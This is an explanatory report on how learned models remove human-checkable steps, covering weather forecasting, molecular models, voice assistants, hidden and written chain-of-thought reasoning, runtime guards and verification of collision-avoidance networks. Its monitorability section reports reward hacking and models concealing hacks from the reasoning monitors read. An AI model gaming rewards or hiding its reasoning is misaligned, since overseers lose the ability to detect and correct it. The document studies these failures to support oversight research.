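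More recently, *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) found that a network without built-in symmetry matched or beat published models on properties such as a molecule's response to an electric field, and took less compute to run. Its rotation errors shrank as the network grew and had little effect on most of the quantities tested. On current evidence, developers can drop built-in symmetry without losing accuracy on at least some of these tasks. However, they lose the proof that the model handles rotation correctly for every molecule, and have to measure rotation errors on a sample instead.

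Engineers also lose a constraint point. In many physics-based networks, each atom interacts directly only with atoms inside a set radius that engineers can change. Kreiman and colleagues' transformer learned a similar limit. In its early layers, attention, which measures how strongly one atom influences the calculation for another, dropped off at around 6 to 12 Å. But nothing in the program enforces this distance, and in some parts of the network attention increased with distance.

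### Weather forecasting without the equations

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box changes. For the air in one box, the basic rule is

new mass = old mass + inflow − outflow

The outflow from one box is the inflow to its neighbours, so moving air does not change the total. Engineers can also inspect or switch off a single process, such as rain formation, to see whether it caused an error. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European weather centre ECMWF and the American Global Forecast System (GFS) both work this way.

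Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather predict the next state of the atmosphere directly from the current one, then use each prediction as input to forecast further ahead. They learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with simulation. They run orders of magnitude faster than physics-based models, but they have no equations that enforce conservation of air or water. ECMWF has run its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based IFS since 2025.

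*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023), an early warning from ECMWF, concluded that Pangu-Weather's forecasts lacked the fidelity and physical consistency of physics-based ones.

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) measured such problems in several models. It added up the air, water and energy over the whole globe in a ten-day forecast from every day of 2020, and calculated how fast each total drifted. It also measured the *effective resolution*, the length scale at which a forecast retains less than half the wind energy in ERA5. The table's figures for water and energy are relative to the trend in ERA5. HRES is the high-resolution version of the IFS, and NeuralGCM combines equations with networks.

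| Model | Dry air, per day | Water, per day | Energy, per day | Effective resolution, 12 hours → 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003% | −0.10% | −0.010% | 112 → 112 km |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023% | −0.27% | −0.018% | 269 → 505 km |
| GraphCast | −0.0031% | +0.18% | −0.002% | 320 → 1,127 km |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001% | +0.02% | +0.003% | 315 → 315 km |

GraphCast loses about 160 billion tonnes of dry air a day, though this is a tiny fraction of the atmosphere. Over ten days, it also gains nearly 2% more water than ERA5. The physics-based model loses water, and its energy drifts faster than GraphCast's.

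These models lose detail because of how developers train them. Suppose a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to hit town A or town B. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 10² + 10² = 200 if it is wrong, or 100 on average. A forecast of 5 for both towns always has an error of 5² + 5² = 50. Training to minimise average squared error therefore favours forecasting a weak storm in both towns, even though that outcome will never happen.

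### Better forecasts can still break the rules

*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Bonavita. It compares six learned models with GFS on 820 heatwaves, cold spells, periods of heavy rain and tropical cyclones between 2022 and 2025. For each forecast, it calculates quantities that combine several variables, such as how quickly winds bring moisture together, and scores how closely they match ERA5. On the overall scale of 0 to 100, GFS scored 26.8, while the best learned model, FengWu, scored 46.0, GraphCast 42.4 and Pangu-Weather 42.1.

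The comparison favours the learned models, because they started from ERA5 data while GFS started from its own estimate of the weather. When the researchers scored GFS against its own later estimates, its score rose to 30.3, still below the weakest learned model's 35.5. They do not claim that learned models are better in general, and ECMWF's physics-based model was not in the test.

The score also doesn't measure whether a forecast obeys physical laws. A forecast can conserve water exactly and still score poorly because it puts the rain in the wrong place. Learned models may therefore match real heatwaves and storms more closely than GFS while slowly gaining or losing water.

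Ordinary accuracy scores can hide differences in physical structure. For the cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 standard measures of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure-level height, but their physical scores for the storm differed by 9.5 points.

### Keeping some equations

NeuralGCM keeps a hand-written solver for large-scale air movements and uses networks for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. Its water drift was about a tenth of GraphCast's, and its forecasts did not become blurrier over ten days. Its near-perfect result for dry air is weaker evidence, because Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated it with surface pressure from ERA5. The solver did not help on every test. NeuralGCM differed from ERA5 about as much as Pangu-Weather did in the relationship between a layer's thickness and its temperature.

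Training NeuralGCM took roughly six times as much computation as training GraphCast or Pangu-Weather, even though it used a coarser grid, with points 0.7° apart instead of 0.25°. Kasteleyn and colleagues did not compare the models' forecast accuracy, so their results show a disadvantage in training but not whether NeuralGCM's forecasts are also less accurate.

Developers can also build a single rule into a model's output. For example, relative humidity can be calculated from temperature and dew point. At 20 °C with a dew point of 10 °C, it is a little over 50%, but a network that predicts all three numbers separately might give 60%. If the network predicts only temperature and dew point, and a written formula calculates relative humidity, the three are always consistent. *Physics-constrained deep learning postprocessing of temperature and humidity* (2022) tested built-in constraints of this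 kind in a network that corrects forecasts for individual weather stations. The constraints eliminated all violations except rounding errors. The study also tested a penalty for violations during training, and raising the penalty's weight had little or no effect on accuracy until the weight reached 0.995 out of 1.

AIFS limits its outputs to rule out impossible values such as negative rainfall. These limits are easy to enforce because each applies to one place at one time. Conserving the world's total water is harder, because correcting an excess also requires a rule for where to remove it.

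### Which checks survive

The new models still output atom positions, temperatures and pressures, so outsiders can test the results without understanding the network. The test for chirality takes only a few multiplications. If an atom at position z has neighbours at a, b and c, the sign of

(a − z) · [(b − z) × (c − z)]

is positive for one mirror-image form and negative for the other. With z at the origin and the neighbours at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the result is +1. Swapping b and c gives −1.

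| Check | How to run it | A wrong prediction that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chirality | Calculate the sign above | The correct form of a drug, attached to the wrong part of the protein |
| Overlap | Compare distances between atoms with their radii | A protein in its closed shape when it should be open |
| Rotation | Turn the molecule, run the model again and compare | A force that is 20% too strong in every direction |
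| Conservation | Add up the air or water over the globe | A storm that hits the wrong coast |

Like proof checkers in mathematics, these tests work regardless of how the model reached its answer, and a program can use them to reject faulty predictions. Only the rotation test requires the tester to be able to run the model.

The second row of the table describes a real failure. The protein cereblon is open on its own and closes when certain ligands attach to it, but Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape with or without them. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a review, reports that when Masters and colleagues altered the residues where ligands attach, AlphaFold 3's predictions were still biased towards structures memorised from its training data. Catching errors like these takes a laboratory experiment or a deliberately altered input, whereas a weather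 forecast can be checked against the actual weather after a few days.

A failed check also doesn't locate the cause. The global total shows that GraphCast gains water, but not which part of the network adds it. In a physics-based model, an engineer could start with the code for evaporation and rain.

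## Voice assistants and reasoning models: losing the written intermediate step

Unlike weather forecasts, an assistant's answers can rarely be checked against later events, so overseers depend more on its intermediate outputs. These are sometimes ordinary text, such as the transcript inside a voice assistant or the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Many voice products no longer pass a transcript from one model to the next, and newer language models can do more without written reasoning.

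### Three models in a row

ChatGPT's first voice mode used three models. One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. All three were learned, so the only part people had designed by hand was the interface between them, which was plain text both into and out of the language model.

Suppose a bank builds an assistant this way, and a customer asks, "Can I move my savings into my son's account?" A program can check the transcript before the language model receives it, and check the reply before the customer hears it. The bank can store both texts and search a year of calls for the word "savings". If the first model transcribed "son's account" as "sun's account", an engineer can correct the transcript and run the language model again. If the bank doesn't want the assistant to call any investment "guaranteed", one line of code can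 delete the word from every reply, so customers won't hear it unless the third model has a fault.

The interface also prevented some behaviour by leaving out the sound of the customer's voice. Without it, the language model could not recognise the speaker or guess an accent, and the third model could not imitate the customer. Nobody had to train the models to avoid these behaviours or test for them.

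But the transcript also lost useful information. "I'm fine" looks the same whether the speaker is cheerful or crying. The design was slow too, with an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

### GPT-4o: one network for sound and text

In 2024 OpenAI trained a single network, GPT-4o, to take in and produce both text and sound. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average and sometimes in 232, about as fast as a person in conversation. The network can respond to tone, accents and background noise, and produce sound effects and song as well as words.

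During testing, GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI had to use training and guards to prevent behaviour that the text interface had made impossible.

| Behaviour | What OpenAI added | Result in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking in an unapproved voice | Training on preset voices, and a separate classifier that stops the output | The classifier caught every meaningful deviation |
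| Identifying a person by voice | Training to refuse | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% |
| Guessing traits such as intelligence or accent | Training to refuse or hedge | Correct responses rose from 60% to 84% |

The voice classifier is the most reliable of the three safeguards because it works even when GPT-4o's training fails. Its precision in English was 96%, so about 4 of every 100 stops were mistakes. The other two safeguards depend on GPT-4o, which failed to refuse 2% of requests to identify a speaker.

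OpenAI kept word-level checks by transcribing both sides of the conversation and running its existing moderation model on the text. These checks can block a harmful reply, but GPT-4o does not work from the transcript, just as Tesla's network does not steer from the list of objects it can display. Correcting "sun" to "son" in the transcript would no longer change the model's input. The moderation model also receives only words, so it cannot tell a joke from a threat by tone of voice.

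Safety training on text carried over well to speech. When OpenAI converted its written tests to audio and scored transcripts of the answers, 93% were safe, compared with 95% for text. But the test speech was synthetic, and OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions made the safeguards less reliable, so the gap may be larger in ordinary use.

### Voice products in 2026

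OpenAI's newest voice system, GPT-Live, removes another separate part, the *turn detector*, which earlier systems used to decide when the user had finished speaking. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* explains that the new model doesn't need one because it can listen and speak at the same time. Agora, which sells voice technology, found that GPT-Live was only 205 milliseconds faster than its predecessor at the median, but was interrupted by mistake in 1 of 60 tests, compared with 22 for the predecessor. It also sometimes joined conversations not addressed to it. An engineer could have looked for such an error in a turn detector's decisions, but in GPT-Live the same network decides when to speak and what to say.

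GPT-Live passes harder questions to a separate language model such as GPT-5.5. If it sends these requests as text, OpenAI could again have a message to inspect, but only for the questions it passes on.

According to *One model talks, another one thinks*, OpenAI has not yet released an interface that lets other companies build on GPT-Live, and offers GPT-Realtime-2 instead. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives GPT-Realtime-2's delay as 1.12 seconds with minimal reasoning and 2.33 seconds with high reasoning. The high-reasoning delay is close to the 2.8 seconds of the old design with GPT-3.5, though the measurements may not be comparable.

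Some developers still prefer three separate models. *Agent in the middle* describes a team that considered GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech model. The model would have become the agent, the part that decides what to do, and the team would have had to rebuild its tools, memory and approval steps inside OpenAI's system. The team also wanted to send hard questions to a stronger model. GPT-Live can do this, but OpenAI chooses the model. Approval steps are constraint points because they let a person stop an action before the assistant takes it. The team kept them because its product depended on them, and offered no evidence on whether they make its assistant safer. Other developers keep three models to save money, to use a custom voice, or to be able to replace one model at a time.

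### Why reasoning models write things down

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. If asked how many eggs are left from three boxes of 12 after five break, it might write "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 5 = 31". Unlike Stockfish's old evaluation, this written reasoning was never hand-engineered, because nobody wrote the steps or the rules for producing them. But people can read it, and designers can choose whether to keep it.

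In a standard transformer, the channel is also part of the calculation. The model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h_t, from which it calculates a probability for every possible next token:

probabilities = softmax(W h_t)

W is a table of learned weights that gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, converts it into an embedding, and feeds that into the first layer. The last layer's results can return to the first layer only through the chosen token, so a calculation that needs more successive steps than the model has layers has to pass through the text. Shorter calculations can take place entirely inside the layers, and the text need not match them.

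### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Meta's Coconut method, described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), skips the choice of a token and feeds the hidden state h_t back in as the next input. The model does this a fixed number of times and then writes its answer.

A hidden state can carry far more information than a token. GPT-2, the language model that Hao and colleagues used, chooses from 50,257 tokens, so each choice carries less than 16 bits. A hidden state in the smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits if each number is stored in 16 bits. The model may use only a small part of that capacity, but someone who reads one token per step could still miss a great deal.

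Coconut learned to reason this way in stages, starting with full written solutions. Each later stage replaced another written step with one or two hidden states, until no written steps remained. Hao and colleagues tested it on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through a network of rules.

| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
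|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with a meaningless "pause" token in place of each hidden state | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the written steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Most of Coconut's lead of almost 20 points over written reasoning on ProsQA came from its training schedule, since a model trained in the same stages without hidden states did nearly as well (last two rows). The hidden states clearly helped on GSM8k, though Coconut still scored 8.8 points below written reasoning there. It took about 8 steps per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. Without the staged training, its GSM8k score fell to 14.4%, below that of the model that answered directly, so Coconut depended on readable solutions to learn from.

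Hao and colleagues could recover some of the hidden reasoning. In one puzzle, they made the model go back to writing after one hidden step and found that it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to the word "lempus". After two hidden steps, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different path. The model had apparently kept several paths open, whereas written reasoning commits to one. But when the model that reasoned in words reached a dead end on the same puzzle, it wrote "Every yumpus is a rempus", and anyone could see that the puzzle contained no such rule.

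Later methods differ in how much they leave to read. CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes, trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes two others. SoftCoT takes its hidden reasoning from a small assistant model. SoftThinking feeds back a weighted mixture of token embeddings, for example

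0.6 × e("six") + 0.4 × e("five")

where e is a token's embedding. An overseer could still read this step as "probably six, possibly five", so SoftThinking keeps more of the inspection point than Coconut does. The study of CODI and Coconut used models with at most four billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. Coconut's loss on GSM8k may not hold for newer methods or larger models.

### How much does written reasoning reveal?

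In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper arguing that developers can watch a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. They expected this monitoring to work best on hard tasks, where the model needs the text as working memory. They called the opportunity fragile because new training methods or hidden reasoning could end it, and asked developers to measure and report how well the monitoring works.

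OpenAI published such measurements in December 2025. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave one model's reasoning to a second model, the *monitor*, and tested what the monitor could work out from it. In one type of test, the researchers changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to tell whether the change had affected the answer. In another, it had to identify how the first model had solved a problem. In a third, it had to predict a property of the result, such as whether a program cheated on its tests.

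Monitors given the model's reasoning did much better than monitors given only its actions, and longer reasoning was generally more revealing. Guan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in training runs for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at that scale.

They also identified a "monitorability tax". A small model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it takes more compute to run. In an invented example, the large model uses two units of compute per token and needs 1,000 tokens, while the small one uses one unit per token and needs 3,000. The small model then uses 3,000 units instead of 2,000, a tax of 50% by Leike's measure. The real tax will depend on the models and the task.

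Developers who want written reasoning to stay informative may also have to forgo the early improvement that comes from using it in training. Earlier experiments at OpenAI rewarded models partly for what a monitor found in their reasoning. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved, but after too much of it they still cheated often and no longer revealed it in their reasoning.

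OpenAI's next results were reassuring. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reported that models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on request. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, later pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet.

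By September the results were getting worse. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI reported this decline, as the 2025 position paper had recommended. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written that paper (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). The EU's code of practice requires companies to report such changes to the European AI Office.

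Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes by measuring how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that predicted text better before further training could do more without written reasoning. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects its models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models.

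This makes it harder to keep a model's reasoning in writing. A developer would lose little by giving up Coconut's hidden states, given its results so far. But better text prediction is one of the main ways language models improve, and few developers would give it up to make a model write more down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better prediction is linked to less written reasoning, though the evidence is only correlational. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers several times before it chooses a token. Such a model can do more computation per word without writing it down, even though its reasoning still looks like ordinary text.

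Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training directly for monitorability improved it in models where it had degraded and in models where it had not. It is unclear whether the gains last through further training.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now show users of their newest models only a summary of the reasoning, so users and independent researchers cannot check the full text that the companies' own monitors read.

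### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a *reward hack*, a solution that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as a program that works only on the tests used to grade it.

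In the results Cheng quotes, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If there were 100 hacks at the start, the 26% rise would bring the total to 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have grown from about 11 to 46, roughly fourfold, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

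Google also did a comparable run in which the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. The amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was only one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a commercial model.

Intermediate text can therefore stay readable but stop being informative. When a developer switches to hidden vectors, overseers notice at once because there is no text to read. In Google's run, the text still made sense, and the researchers could detect the change only because they had a separate way to recognise hacks in the solutions.

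## Checks placed outside the learned model

In Google's experiment, researchers could recognise a hack from the solution alone, whatever the model had written about it. A guard similarly checks each action while a system is running, without needing information about how the model chose it. Engineers can test the guard, or prove things about it, even if nobody understands the model.

### A simple controller in reserve

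Engineers first developed the *Simplex architecture* to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to systems that use deep learning. A high-performance controller, which nobody has shown to be safe, normally runs the machine. A simple safe controller is the backup, and a monitor decides when to switch to it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

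The safe controller doesn't have to perform the system's whole task. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military jets from hitting the ground. Its safe controller performs a fixed roll and pull-up. It couldn't fly a mission, but it is much easier to test than a controller that could. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) relies on the same difference in ease of testing for machines run by large general-purpose models.

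The hard part is the switching rule, because the monitor has to act while the safe controller can still succeed. Suppose a learned model drives a warehouse cart towards a wall at its top speed of 2 m/s. The safe controller can only brake, at 2 m/s², so it needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m to stop. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, during which the cart can travel 0.2 m. It leaves the learned model in control only if

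distance to the wall − 0.2 ≥ 1

At 1.3 m from the wall, the cart passes the check because at least 1.1 m will remain at the next one. At 1.1 m it fails, so the brakes take over and stop the cart 0.1 m from the wall.

This reasoning holds for any learned model, however badly it drives, because it uses only the cart's top speed. But it assumes that the measured distance is right, that the monitor runs on time, and that the brakes work as specified. On a wet floor where the brakes slow the cart at only 1 m/s², the cart needs 2 m to stop and hits the wall.

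Engineers also have to decide what happens after a switch to the safe controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge forever. Their version can retrain the neural network to behave more safely and return control to it. They tested it on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) does not require the safe controller to be proven safe in advance, and instead checks commands while the system runs. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably avoided collisions among groups of F-16s despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands.

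### Shielding, on four squares

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, automated the design of the switching rule for programs that learn from rewards. People supply a safety rule and an *abstraction*, a rough model of everything the environment might do. Before training starts, an algorithm uses them to compute a *shield*, which specifies the actions to forbid in each situation.

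One of their test worlds was a 9 × 9 grid where a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. A smaller, invented version has four squares in a row with a wall at each end. Square 1 is empty and squares 2, 3 and 4 hold bombs. The robot starts on square 1, can move left, move right or stay, and may not spend more than two steps in a row on bombs. The algorithm works backwards from the violations:

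1. List every state, meaning a square together with the number of steps in a row the robot has spent on bombs.
2. Mark every state with a count of 3 as lost.
3. Mark a state as lost if every move from it leads to a lost state, and repeat until nothing changes. Square 3 with a count of 2 is lost, because both its neighbours hold bombs.
4. In each remaining state, forbid the moves that lead to a lost state.

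| Square | Steps in a row on bombs | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stay, right |
| 2 | 1 | Stay, left |
| 2 | 2 | Left |

The shield stops the robot from moving to square 3 because anything the robot did next would break a rule, even though arriving there would not.

If the environment can respond in several ways, the algorithm forbids any action that some response could turn into a loss. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a water tank must stay below 100 litres. Once the inflow valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, letting in up to 2 litres a second, and there may be no outflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the inflow could raise the level from 94 litres to 100.

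Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, that the system never breaks the rule, and that the shield forbids nothing it could safely allow, given the abstraction. These guarantees hold only if the abstraction covers everything that can happen. If 3 litres a second flow into the tank, which the abstraction doesn't cover, the algorithm treats the game as already won and the shield stops forbidding anything.

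The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. A learner whose unsafe choices are always replaced may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Computing the shields for two grid worlds took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only robots without a shield were penalized for breaking the rules. Shielded programs did at least as well as unshielded ones in every experiment, and they learned faster in most because they wasted less time on disasters.

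### What a guard costs

A guard reduces performance each time it intervenes, whether or not it was right to. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous actions the guard stops, f the share of safe actions it stops by mistake, and c the time lost per stop. The time lost per action is

(d × h + (1 − d) × f) × c

Suppose a delivery robot takes a million one-second actions, 100 of which are dangerous, and each stop delays it by 20 seconds. All these numbers are invented.

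| | Narrow safety margin | Wide safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Safe actions stopped by mistake | 0.1%, or about 1,000 | 1%, or about 10,000 |
| Time lost | 6.1 hours | 56 hours |
| Loss relative to 278 hours of driving | 2.2% | 20% |

Dangerous actions are so rare that 91% of the stops with the narrow margin are mistakes, even though the guard wrongly stops only one safe action in a thousand. The wide margin prevents one more dangerous action but adds 50 hours of delay, which is worthwhile if that action would have killed someone but not if it would have scratched a wall. The result also depends heavily on c. Even with the narrow margin, the robot stops about every 15 minutes, so few long trips would finish if the safe controller kept control permanently after a stop, as in the traditional Simplex design.

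Research systems give some idea of how far engineers can reduce this loss. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines an ideal guard as one that intervenes only when an action would take the system outside the largest set of states in which it can remain safe. A guard that enforces a smaller set is also safe but blocks more actions and can hurt performance.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a network to a guard that corrects a controller's commands. The network estimates how much correction a choice now will require later. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, the guard's average intervention effort, a measure of how strongly it altered the commands, was about 50% lower than a conventional guard's. This figure doesn't measure any change in travel time. The guard keeps its original safety conditions, so under the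 study's assumptions errors in the network make it less efficient but not less safe.

Developers can also train the learned model to need fewer interventions. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learned tactics that avoided unnecessary overrides when they were trained with the same guard they would later use. That guard relied on a learned estimate of which actions are safe, so it lacks the certainty of a shield computed from exact rules. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the abstraction automatically from a grid-world simulator, so developers don't have to write it by hand. This works because the simulator already contains the exact rules, whereas developers shielding a delivery robot would still have to write a model of the street.

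These results, like the loss of about 30 Elo from KataGo's passing rule, suggest that a guard can work with little loss of performance when the rule is simple and the guard has access to the exact state. They are weak evidence about traffic, where neither condition holds.

### Aircraft collision avoidance: rules, a table, then networks

A developer who can prove that a learned model has a property may not need a guard for it. The standard test case for such proofs is a system that keeps drones from hitting other aircraft.

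Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose logic engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers instead describe the problem mathematically, and a program calculates which advice best prevents collisions without too many needless alarms. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, stores the results in tables. It chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

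*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five such tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers every combination of 10 times until the aircraft reach the same height, 41 distances, 39 × 39 angles and 12 × 12 speeds, which makes almost 90 million situations. For each situation, the table gives the expected penalty for every advisory, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest. An engineer can look up any entry and a program can check them all, even though nobody wrote the numbers by hand.

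The tables took up over 2 GB, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling under 3 MB, to imitate them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such testing isn't enough for a network, which accepts any distance or angle and could fail at a point between the ones tested.

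Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that can prove a property for every input in a range. Each network they tested has 300 hidden units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once the program assumes which of the two every unit does, the whole network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

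A network with two units shows how a program can avoid most of them. Let

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

for x between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that y is never above 1. Each term is at most 1, which proves only that y ≤ 2. So we split the problem. If x is positive, the second term is zero and y = x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and y = −x. In both cases y ≤ 1, and we have covered infinitely many inputs with two short calculations. Reluplex puts off such splits for as long as it can. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the calculated limits often settled all the others.

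The researchers tested ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If an intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If an intruder is distant and much slower, the cost score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| If an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
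| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Out of time on the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

Checking the false property was useful because Reluplex produced a specific input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee its answers. Checking the property about distant intruders took about 110 hours of computation.

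### Did the networks copy the table?

Checking ten properties leaves most of a network's behaviour unexamined. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the original tables, point by point. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the tables' advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it was to turn.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) had reported that the compressed versions performed as well as the table in simulation. Both findings can be true, because the comparison counts a network as wrong when it advises a weak left turn and the table advises a strong one, even though the aircraft may still miss each other. The comparison also gives rare situations the same weight as common ones. But the simulations can't show that every disagreement is harmless, and the disagreements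 are concentrated where an aircraft needs to turn.

Boniol and colleagues also offer an exact alternative. A *binary decision diagram* represents a table as a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation and merges branches that lead to the same answers. With the questions in a good order, the diagram for one table has 483,638 nodes and gives the same advice as the table in every situation. To check a property, a program computes the set of situations that violate it. If the set is empty, the property holds. Otherwise, its members are the counterexamples. The diagram leaves out the costs of the advisories that were not chosen, so an engineer can no longer see how close the decision was. Still, it uses far less memory than the tables and runs on small onboard computers, so a learned model was not the only way to solve ACAS Xu's memory problem.

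### What network verification can handle in 2026

Reluplex's many successors compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 properties and refuting 47, with less than two minutes allowed per problem.

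The leading tools first calculate rough limits on the output, like y ≤ 2 above, then split the problem where the limits are too loose. They run on graphics processors and can handle some large networks.

| Problem set | Size of networks | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | All 18 proved |
| Image classifiers trained to resist small changes | Not listed | 38 of 60 solved |
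| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | None of 45 proved, 36 refuted |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | All 200 proved by one tool, 123 by the next best |

Difficulty therefore depends on what a tool has to prove as well as on size. In most of the image problems, the tool checks whether slightly changing the pixels of one particular picture could change the label. A proof covers only that picture and its near-copies, so it does not show whether the classifier will recognise other pictures.

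ACT, the tool that proved all 200 transformer properties, gave ten wrong answers on other problems, so its transformer result calls for some caution. The transformer problems would also rarely expose a false claim of proof, because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed them, had removed most of those with known counterexamples. Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One early prototype did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug.

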